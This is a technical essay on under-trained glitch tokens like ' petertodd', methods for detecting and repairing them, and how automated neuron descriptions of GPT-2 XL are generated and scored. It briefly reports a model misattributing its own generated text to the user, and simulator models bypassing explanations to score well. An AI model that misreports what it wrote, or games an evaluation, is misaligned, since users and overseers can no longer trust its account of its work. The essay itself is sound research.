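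It is also unclear how much these positions affect behaviour. One reader suggested that GPT-J's separate matrices make it worse at repeating rare tokens. This is plausible because, in a model with a shared matrix, a token's embedding tends to raise that token's output score, which should help with copying. This may partly explain why GPT-2 XL copied more of the anomalous tokens than GPT-J did. But GPT-2 small also has a shared matrix, and it copied hardly any more of them than GPT-J.

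" petertodd" is not in any of the three anomalous groups. That is weak evidence, since each group has only about twenty members and more than a hundred glitch tokens are known. Still, it fits the other signs that GPT-2 had some training on the token. (Tokens near the centroid also crowd into almost every list of nearest neighbours, which makes similarity searches harder to read.)

### Finding under-trained tokens automatically

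Land and Bartolo turned these regularities into a detection method. They first set aside tokens that they can't test fairly. Some contain only part of a character. Others are unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never produces them from text. They identify a token as unreachable if converting it to text and tokenizing that text again gives something different.

They then rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained their embeddings look. For a model with separate matrices, they use the length of the input embedding, on the theory that untouched rows stay short. For a model with a shared matrix, they need a few tokens that are known to be unused. They average those tokens' rows to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$ and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

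$$C_v = 1 - \frac{u_v \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_v\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The result is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, which is useful here because unseen tokens should share a direction but not necessarily a length.

Finally, Land and Bartolo test the top-ranked 2% of tokens on the model itself, with three prompts that would make almost any model produce an ordinary token. One shows a device that has copied its input many times, another is a conversation about what the string means, and the third repeats the string. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all three prompts. This test is strict, so some tokens it doesn't confirm still cause errors in normal use.

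The ranking could be checked on the open model OLMo because counts of how often each token occurred in its training text were available. The indicators followed those counts across ten orders of magnitude. OLMo also provided an accidental test of the weight-decay formula. Its first version used no weight decay, and the lengths of its embeddings did not help identify unseen tokens. Version 1.7 applied weight decay to the embeddings, and the lengths of the unseen tokens' embeddings fell to nearly zero.

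The results across models also help to test the mismatch explanation, because several models borrowed their vocabulary from another.

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 175 of 993 |
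| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 800 of 5,117 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 of 5,117 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the text they trained it on, and it has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary but different training text, and it has about 17 times as many. GPT-J and Phi-2 likewise have more than GPT-2 XL, though Land and Bartolo ranked GPT-2's tokens by a different indicator. This is good evidence that mismatched text is a major cause. It can't be the only one, because the two Gemma models have the same vocabulary and the smaller has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Model size or the amount of training probably matters too.

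### Newer detectors and newer models

Later methods rely less on knowing in advance where under-trained tokens lie. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes two of them. GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and looks for dense clusters, and its developers studied 182,517 tokens across seven models. GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

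$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. GlitchMiner uses the gradient of the entropy to decide which tokens to try next. Since it makes no assumption about the layout of the embeddings, the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL should not trouble it.

Researchers who train their own models can also plant unused tokens in the vocabulary as the reference for Land and Bartolo's method. *From Where Words Come* (2026) did this with three tokens in models of computer code. *MUTANT* (2025) used dummy tokens to compare two vocabularies built from the same text. The first 90% of the two vocabularies was identical. For the last 10%, one tokenizer continued to merge pieces of words, while the other could also merge across several words. The multi-word vocabulary contained far fewer under-trained tokens, which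 suggests that how a tokenizer fills its last slots affects their number even when the text is the same.

*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct measurements, using rows of the embedding matrix that cannot have been trained. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 243 rows that belong to no token and only pad the matrix to a convenient size. Their median length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Four recent models also have tokens for 13 byte values that can never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In each model, exactly those 13 of the 128 byte values used for non-English characters and symbols had the short embeddings of untrained tokens.

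Embedding length is therefore an excellent sign that a token had no training, at least in these models, but a poor guide to how much training the other tokens had. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical length rises with frequency until a token makes up about one in 10,000 tokens of the text, and then falls. In two of the other models, it starts to fall at about one in 100,000. In MiniCPM5-2B, all 478 reserved tokens have exactly the same output row, which fits the gradient argument. Identical gradient updates would produce this if the rows had also started out identical, although the developers may simply have overwritten them.

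### Half-learned tokens in GPT-5

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's embeddings, but in 2025 it released two open models, called gpt-oss. Their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, and GPT-5 also uses GPT-4o's tokenizer. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, could therefore pick out suspicious tokens in the open models and try them on GPT-5. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

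Finke also selected Chinese tokens whose embeddings had especially large norms, many of them advertising phrases from gambling and pornography sites. Each model tried four times to translate each token and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which served as a control, was always right.

These tokens had long embeddings, which is odd because rare tokens should have short ones, and Finke found no firm explanation. One reader warned that embedding length depends on several things, including weight decay and whether the matrices are shared. The translations are better evidence because GPT-5 doesn't receive a token's letters, so if it can translate one of these tokens, it must have learned the meaning from text that contained the token.

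The Abkhaz example resembles the transpositions that Watkins saw in GPT-3, except that its wrong answer was close in meaning to the right one. A token can evidently be trained enough to acquire associations but too little for the model to copy it reliably. " petertodd" was probably in this state in GPT-3, given that the model linked it to both Bitcoin and villains.

Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. Besides a broad count of glitch tokens, they report how many failed the repetition test alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11,733 did, still 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. But the test Tang and colleagues used is easier to fail. They give a single instruction and require an exact match, so a model could fail by dropping a leading space. Land and Bartolo give the model many examples to follow and look only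 for tokens that it almost never produces. Most of the 11,733 are therefore probably closer to the "merely confused" tokens of 2023 than to " petertodd".

The report about Claude Opus 5 that Tang and colleagues cite, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), concerns a short, unfinished prompt rather than a strange token. The prompt is "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude appears to continue it with text of its own, and then says the text came from the user.

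### Glitch tokens and neuron activations

Neuron descriptions can only help if glitch tokens have a recognisable effect on neurons. Research behind GlitchProber, a 2024 tool, found that glitch tokens produce markedly different attention patterns and middle-layer values from ordinary tokens, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). GlitchProber uses these differences to detect glitch tokens, then tries to repair them by correcting the activations of particular neurons.

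Tang and colleagues compared this repair with three others. The table shows the average share of glitch tokens that each method fixed across the ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Neuron activations, mainly in later layers | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding, by mixing in those of normal neighbours | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Feed-forward layers, by adding a small trained component | 70.7% |
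| GlitchPatch | The input, by spelling the same text with other tokens | 85.1% |

GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with several tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. A model that received "fortawesome" as one token described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when it received the same letters as several tokens. Most of the failures therefore come from the token rather than the string. The choice of replacement tokens matters a great deal, though. Undoing the token's last merge fixed only around 40% of cases in three models, whereas GlitchPatch searches for the best split for each token.

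GlitchProber's low figure might mean that correcting neurons in the later layers is too late, because earlier layers have already processed a bad embedding. But the comparison is between particular tools, and Tang and colleagues developed the one that performed best. GlitchProber's own comparison does suggest that glitch tokens have a measurable effect on activations. This statistical evidence can show that a neuron's activation is abnormal for a given token, but not which concept, if any, the neuron represents.

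## How does a neuron get a description in words, and how is it scored?

GPT-2 XL has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so Bills and colleagues used GPT-4. One instance of GPT-4, the explainer, reads text on which a neuron activates strongly and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another instance, the simulator, is given only that description and predicts the neuron's activations on other text. The description scores higher the more closely these predictions match the real activations.

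### From activations to a sentence

OpenAI first ran a sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the sample as 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, or 3.84 million tokens in total. For each neuron, OpenAI then picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) instead gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. OpenAI may have used some of those 20 to write descriptions and others to score them.

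The explainer receives each excerpt as a list, with one token per line and its activation beside it. The activations are scaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's strongest activation and negative values become 0. This format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone, and Lee and colleagues measured an average prompt length of 2,338 tokens, including a few worked examples. The explainer then completes a sentence about the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the resulting descriptions, such as "days of the week" and "color-related words".

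GPT-4, the explainer, has a newer vocabulary than GPT-2. If " petertodd" appeared in an excerpt, GPT-4 would read it as several ordinary tokens, so it should not glitch on the string.

### Predictions from the description alone

The simulator receives the description and a new excerpt, in which the word "unknown" stands in for each activation. At each of these places, GPT-4 assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

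$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)$$

For example, if GPT-4 assigns a probability of 50% each to 5 and 7, the simulated activation is 6. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the "unknown" placeholders let GPT-4 process a whole excerpt in one pass instead of one pass per token.

The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $\hat{a}_t$. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the version in OpenAI's code, which pools the tokens of all the test excerpts before calculating:

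$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A bar marks an average over all the tokens. Suppose that the description is "words about money" and that the test text has only five tokens, with these invented activations:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | 0 | 0 |
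| " paid" | 1 | 6 |
| " the" | 0 | 0 |
| " bank" | 4 | 9 |
| " today" | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 1 and the simulated ones average 3. Subtracting the averages gives (−1, 0, −1, 3, −1) and (−3, 3, −3, 6, −3). The products of matching entries add up to 27, and the squares add up to 12 and 72, so

$$r = \frac{27}{\sqrt{12 \times 72}} \approx 0.92$$

The score is high even though every nonzero prediction is much too large, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Doubling all the simulated activations would not change the score. If the description had been "verbs" and the simulator had predicted 10 for " paid" and 0 elsewhere, the score would have been exactly 0. If it had been "the word 'bank'", with 10 for " bank" and 0 elsewhere, the score would have been 0.97. The narrowest description scores highest here, but five tokens aren't enough to show whether the neuron also responds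 to " loan", or whether it stays inactive when " bank" means the bank of a river.

### Strong excerpts and random ones

The choice of test excerpts therefore greatly affects the score. Most neurons barely activate on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation worth predicting. A short description also may not cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht give these as the reasons Bills and colleagues also used top-and-random scoring, which tests a description on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. According to Huang and colleagues, the mixture contains five of each.

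Top-and-random scores are higher than scores on random excerpts alone, but they are also less likely to reveal that a description is incomplete. If a neuron responds strongly to cricket and weakly to tax law, its strongest excerpts will all be about cricket. The description "cricket" could score well because tax law will seldom appear in five random excerpts.

The mixture has a less obvious effect, which Chen works out. A simulator can earn its score in two ways, by predicting which excerpts have high activations overall or by predicting which tokens within an excerpt do:

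$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta} + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within excerpts and $r_b$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in real activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the simulated activations. If a simulator predicts the same activation for every token in an excerpt, then $\hat{\eta} = 1$, the second term is zero and the score is at most $\eta$.

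Chen tested this on 400 neurons from OpenAI's dataset. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. Predicting the excerpt's true average activation for every token in it scored 0.288, though this requires knowing the real activations. OpenAI's files list the five strong excerpts first, and a rule that used only this order scored 0.227. Chen thought of that rule after seeing the data, so its score may be slightly too high.

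GPT-4 can't have exploited the order, because it simulated one excerpt at a time. But the comparison shows that an average score of 0.160 is low. Knowing which excerpts activated the neuron strongly helped more in predicting these activations than reading a typical description did.

### How the descriptions of GPT-2 XL scored

Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 across the full dataset. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulated ones can account for after the best linear rescaling. That share is about 2% for a score of 0.151 and 64% for a score of 0.8.

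OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but described most of them as not very interesting. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the number as about 1,000, or 0.33% of all the neurons, while Huang and colleagues give it as about 1,700, which would be 0.55%. By either count, more than 99% of the neurons score below 0.8.

Scores are lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Scores also fall steeply as the model under study gets larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Descriptions of neurons in GPT-3, which is far larger than GPT-2 XL, would therefore probably score even lower.

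A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, that the simulator misapplied a good one, or that the neuron has no short description. All three seem to have contributed. Bills and colleagues also had contractors write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's. More capable explainers did better, though the gains were slow. Simulators also improved with size but didn't reach human performance.

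The descriptions also tended to be too broad, but revising them helped. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, OpenAI checked the description against GPT-2 XL's activations on them, and GPT-4 then rewrote the description. OpenAI reports that this raised scores.

The best evidence that the neurons themselves are partly responsible for the low scores comes from an experiment with directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Bills and colleagues started from a random direction and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the single neurons, which averaged 0.147. But the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe, so it doesn't show that the model makes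 any particular use of them.

Lee and colleagues tried to improve the explainer's prompt instead. Their simplest prompt shows the plain text of each excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the gain was within the margin of error (0.121 to 0.124), but the new prompt was less than half as long.

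Five of the researchers also rated descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's dataset. They used a scale of 1 to 5 and didn't know which prompt had produced each description. GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt averaged 4.37, but descriptions of similarly chosen neurons scored only 0.228 in the simulation test. Part of the gap may come from using GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4 as the simulator. However, the raters could see the neuron's activations as they read, and a description can look convincing next to the excerpts it summarises but be little help in predicting the neuron's activations on other text. Someone browsing the dataset for an explanation of " petertodd" could be misled in the same way.

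### Token lists instead of sentences

Many neurons respond mainly to particular tokens, and a list of those tokens might describe such a neuron as well as a sentence would. Bills and colleagues tested this with a lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation on each token in a sample of text and predicts that average whenever the token appears again. They also had GPT-4 summarise the top entries in words.

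A lookup table makes the same prediction for a token in every context. If a neuron's activation on " bank" is 4 in articles about finance and 0 in articles about rivers, and the two are equally common, the table always predicts 2. So if a neuron's description predicts its activations better than its lookup table does, the neuron is probably responding to context. Bills and colleagues used this comparison to look for less trivial neurons, and found some that respond to similes.

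Another kind of list can be made from the model's weights, without any text. Multiplying a token's embedding by a neuron's input weights shows how strongly the embedding alone would push the neuron to activate. Multiplying it by the output weights instead shows how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score as the next token. Both numbers can be computed for all 50,257 tokens, however rare, but they leave out the effects of the attention layers and other neurons in between.

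OpenAI released a dataset that contains GPT-4's description of each neuron, the description's score and the simulated activations. For each neuron, it also includes the excerpts that activated it most strongly, samples from several lower ranges of activation and a fully random sample. It also lists the tokens with the highest average activations, the tokens with the largest positive and negative weights, and the most strongly connected neurons in other layers.

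### Putting simulated activations back into the model

Correlation only tests whether a description predicts a neuron's activations. It doesn't test whether the errors matter to what the model writes. Bills and colleagues had a more demanding measure for this, ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and looked at how much the model's predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

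$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu),\, m(x))\big]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over positions. In the numerator, we replace neuron $n$'s activations with the simulated activations $s(x)$, and in the denominator, we replace them with their average $\mu$. The ablation score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change the predictions as much as the average does.

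Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues used it mainly to check whether correlation scoring was a reasonable substitute, and concluded that it was. They also worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that helped the simulator but meant nothing to people. Human judges preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which is evidence against that concern.

Replacing one neuron is a mild test, because errors in a single neuron have little effect. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes a harsher test. The researchers replaced a feed-forward layer with a sparse version, in which few neurons are active at a time, and generated descriptions of its neurons. A language model then estimated the neurons' activations from the descriptions and the surrounding text. Using these estimates damaged the transformer's predictions by an amount statistically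 similar to setting the layer's whole output to zero. So descriptions that look acceptable individually can fail badly when a model has to run on many of them at once.

### Transluce's trained explainer and simulator

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got considerably better scores. They followed OpenAI's method closely in some ways. The main difference is that they trained models for both jobs, whereas Bills and colleagues had only prompted GPT-4.

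Their explainer was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini. Its input was 10 to 20 excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, with the important tokens in double braces. This format worked better than OpenAI's pairs of tokens and activations. The explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, and the simulator's scores determined the best one. Scores can vary widely between candidates. For one neuron, an early version of the explainer produced "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another attempt, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

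Generating so many candidates requires a cheap simulator. Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output each token's activation directly, so they didn't need a huge model and a long prompt. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's descriptions. The expert could also test descriptions on the simulator but wrote only about three per neuron, so the automatic descriptions may have scored higher partly because the automatic method made more attempts.

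These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. The model and the text were different, and Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 strong excerpts and 5 random ones rather than five of each. The simulator had also been trained on similar descriptions, so it may have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't see. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The average score also changed differently with depth, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again.

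Choi and colleagues' simulator had the same vocabulary as the model under study, and at first it couldn't score descriptions that mentioned the special tokens that mark the parts of a chat. They solved this by adding four substitute tokens to the simulator's vocabulary. An under-trained glitch token in Llama's vocabulary could cause similar trouble, because the simulator would receive the same under-trained token. GPT-4 had an advantage here because its vocabulary was separate.

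### Current tools and cheaper scores

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, still offers OpenAI's method. One version, *oai_token-act-pair*, keeps the original prompt but uses later explainers such as GPT-4o. A version from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also gives the explainer the next tokens that the unit promotes most, so the explainer can draw on the unit's output as well as its input. The prompt in this version also calls for shorter answers.

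The site shows a sample of 20 descriptions that this version produced for units in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some are precise, such as "Legal citations" or "Although". But five, including "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness", essentially mean that the explainer found no clear pattern. In 2026, Neuronpedia's description of a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small was a note that there was too little information to determine what the neuron does. The description had no score, although the page had an option to generate a new description with Claude Haiku 4.5.

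Simulating every token is slow, so newer methods often use simpler tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two that have become common. In detection, a language model reads the description and an excerpt and judges whether the excerpt contains what the description names. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These features are not neurons, but the scoring works the same way for both.

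### How reliable the scores are

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found faults in nearly all of these scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) fits 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and runs two sanity checks on them. A sound score should drop when a description misses cases it should cover, and also when it includes cases it shouldn't. Many common methods fail, including those that use top-and-random sampling, as OpenAI's scores do, and those that use only strong activations.

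Scores can also depend on luck. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how far each feature kept its own score with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

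where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score across repeats. A value near 1 means that the scores are stable, and a value near 0 means that they say almost nothing lasting about individual features.

When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions, the simulation score was stable, with values of 0.86 and 0.93. When they drew a new random set of activating excerpts from the same text, the values were −0.02 and −0.05. The top ten or twenty features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores over many features were much more stable.

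Nobody has tested the neurons in GPT-2 XL in this way. If they behave similarly, the dataset is more reliable about whole layers than about single neurons, but an investigation of " petertodd" would need reliable information about single neurons.

A model used to score a description can also get the right answers without using it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can bypass an explanation when they are supposed to use it to predict another model's outputs. Chen found a more mechanical shortcut in fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. By Chen's reconstruction, excerpts in which the feature was inactive had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 in excerpts where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive excerpts, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds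 of excerpt. The language models, which were given the descriptions, were right 83.8% of the time.

This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and Chen found no sign that they followed the number of marks. The descriptions still helped in a test where Chen cut excerpts at random points, so that their layout provided no clues, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate 49 features on them. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features.

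## Can a neuron's description reveal its response to a token that almost never occurs?

The first problem with using OpenAI's neuron descriptions to explain " petertodd" is that they cover GPT-2 XL, while the text about villains, entropy and a powerful AI came from GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released. Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons match even between GPT-2 models of the same design, and GPT-3 also differs from GPT-2 XL in size and training text.

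The descriptions could at best explain GPT-2 XL's own, milder response to " petertodd", which is mostly cryptocurrency associations with an occasional villain. There is at least something to explain, since one of the chatbots that summarised the outputs in *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* judged GPT-2 XL the most likely of the three open models to make " petertodd" an antagonist.

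No one is known to have published a test that looks up " petertodd", or any other glitch token, in the GPT-2 XL descriptions. Fell came closest, but lost interest in " petertodd" after finding that GPT-2 could interpret it. He saw glitchy behaviour with "GoldMagikarp", which might have been a better subject, but he reports nothing about how neurons respond to it. Readers who discussed OpenAI's work in the LessWrong thread *New OpenAI Paper* didn't mention glitch tokens.

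The closest experiment, in *GlitchProber* (2024), doesn't use neuron descriptions. It compares how Meta's Llama 2 processes 6,425 prompts that contain glitch tokens and 6,425 that contain normal ones. When the researchers compressed values from the feed-forward layers to two dimensions and plotted them, the points for glitch tokens were widely scattered. This suggests that glitch tokens in Llama 2 don't all have the same effect on its neurons, though a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what thousands of neurons do.

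### A sample too small to contain the token

Even a careful search of the GPT-2 XL descriptions would probably turn up nothing about " petertodd", because the text behind them probably didn't contain it. By the figures from Lee and colleagues, that text came to only 3.84 million tokens. Suppose that a token makes up one in a billion tokens of the training text. The number of times we should expect it in the sample is

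$$\lambda = \frac{3{,}840{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.00384$$

and the chance that it occurs at least once is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda} \approx 0.0038$$

or about 1 in 260.

One in a billion is a realistic frequency for a very rare GPT-2 token. The fragment " practition" occurs 13 times in the roughly nine billion tokens of OpenWebText. The frequency of " petertodd" is unknown and may well be higher, since GPT-2 learned something about the person.

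| Frequency of the token | Expected occurrences in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.4 | 32% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.8 | 98% |

These figures assume that occurrences are independent. Usernames tend to cluster, with several on one page and none on the next thousand, so a small sample is more likely to miss them all.

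All 307,200 descriptions come from the same sample. If " petertodd" isn't in it, none of the descriptions can reflect a neuron's response to that token. A neuron could respond to " petertodd" twice as strongly as to anything else and still be described as "days of the week", if that is what the excerpts in the sample that activated it most strongly had in common.

OpenAI's method of ranking excerpts would not have hidden a token because it was rare. If " petertodd" had occurred just once and strongly activated a neuron, that excerpt would have ranked first in the neuron's list. It would also have lowered the other activations given to GPT-4, because OpenAI scaled them to the neuron's maximum. If the neuron's activation was 20 on " petertodd" and 5 on the next-strongest token, GPT-4 would have received a 10 for the first and only a 2 or 3 for the second.

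A larger sample would help, but OpenAI would have needed about three billion tokens, 780 times as many as it used, to have a 95% chance of including a token that occurs once in a billion.

### Why the score would hardly change

The explanation score is also unlikely to reveal the gap. The five strong excerpts in each test can't contain a token that the sample lacks. The five random excerpts total only 320 tokens, so the chance that they include a one-in-a-billion token is about 1 in 3 million.

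Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about descriptions that cover too much. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a share $q$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is

$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

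which is tiny when $q$ is tiny. The description would usually get a perfect score.

Scoring on more text would make it likelier that the missing token appears, but its appearance would barely affect the result. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 5 on a word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens, 50 on " petertodd", and 0 on everything else. Its description names only the word, and the simulator predicts the activations on that word perfectly. In a billion tokens with a single " petertodd", the squared activations on the word add up to 2,500,000, while the one on " petertodd" adds 2,500. The averages are small enough to ignore, so

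$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{2{,}500{,}000}{2{,}502{,}500}} \approx 0.9995$$

The description leaves out a response ten times as strong as any other and still gets an almost perfect score. The score is a correlation, which depends mostly on accuracy for common tokens, and under-trained tokens are by definition rare.

When they announced the dataset, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that they had explained what neurons do but not the mechanism behind it, so even a high-scoring description might do very poorly on text unlike the sample.

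### Do neurons respond to what their descriptions name?

Rare tokens are an extreme case, but the descriptions also have trouble with ordinary words. Huang and colleagues tested this on favourable examples, 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with an explanation score of at least 0.8.

Huang and colleagues treated each description as a claim that the neuron has a positive activation on every string that fits the description, and on no others. To test whether the neuron responds to everything it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each. To test whether it responds to anything else, they searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

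On average, 64% of the strings that fit a description activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fit its description (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect description, averaged 0.56. Descriptions that Huang and colleagues paired with random neurons got 0, so the real ones do contain information. Among the real descriptions, a higher explanation score didn't predict a better F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), but all the explanation scores were between 0.8 and 1, which may be too narrow a range to show a relationship.

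The recall figure is more worrying for glitch tokens. The descriptions missed half of the strings that activated these neurons, which were among the best-described in GPT-2 XL.

However, the test is stricter than OpenAI's claim, which was only that descriptions with such scores accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The test counts any activation above zero, so the description "days of the week" would have low recall for a neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and faintly to dozens of other things.

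Some of the missed responses were strong. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" with pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and found that it responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones. They then inspected 100 descriptions that had missed something and found at least six cases in which the neuron also responded to the opposite of what the description named.

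The neuron for "days of the week" also activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". The days that failed to activate it didn't come after "on". The neuron may therefore respond to a kind of phrase, of which "on Wednesday" is the most common example. In most of the other cases, the extra strings that activated the neuron were unrelated to its description but formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected from superposition.

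Precision was also low, even though all these neurons had high explanation scores. EleutherAI points to one reason, which is that descriptions that are too broad can still score well in simulation scoring. If a description mentions the word "stop", for example, the simulator can predict a response to "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Precision was better for descriptions of a string's form, such as its spelling (0.78), than for the rest (0.62). Explaining the villains would require descriptions of meaning, which were in the less precise group.

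### Swapping a neuron's activation

A neuron might respond to villains without causing the model to write about them. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the description of what activates it would be the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues therefore also tested whether neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions, using a technique called an interchange intervention. Take two prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". Run the model on the prompt about 2000 and record the neuron's activation. Then run it on the prompt about 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. In symbols,

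$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

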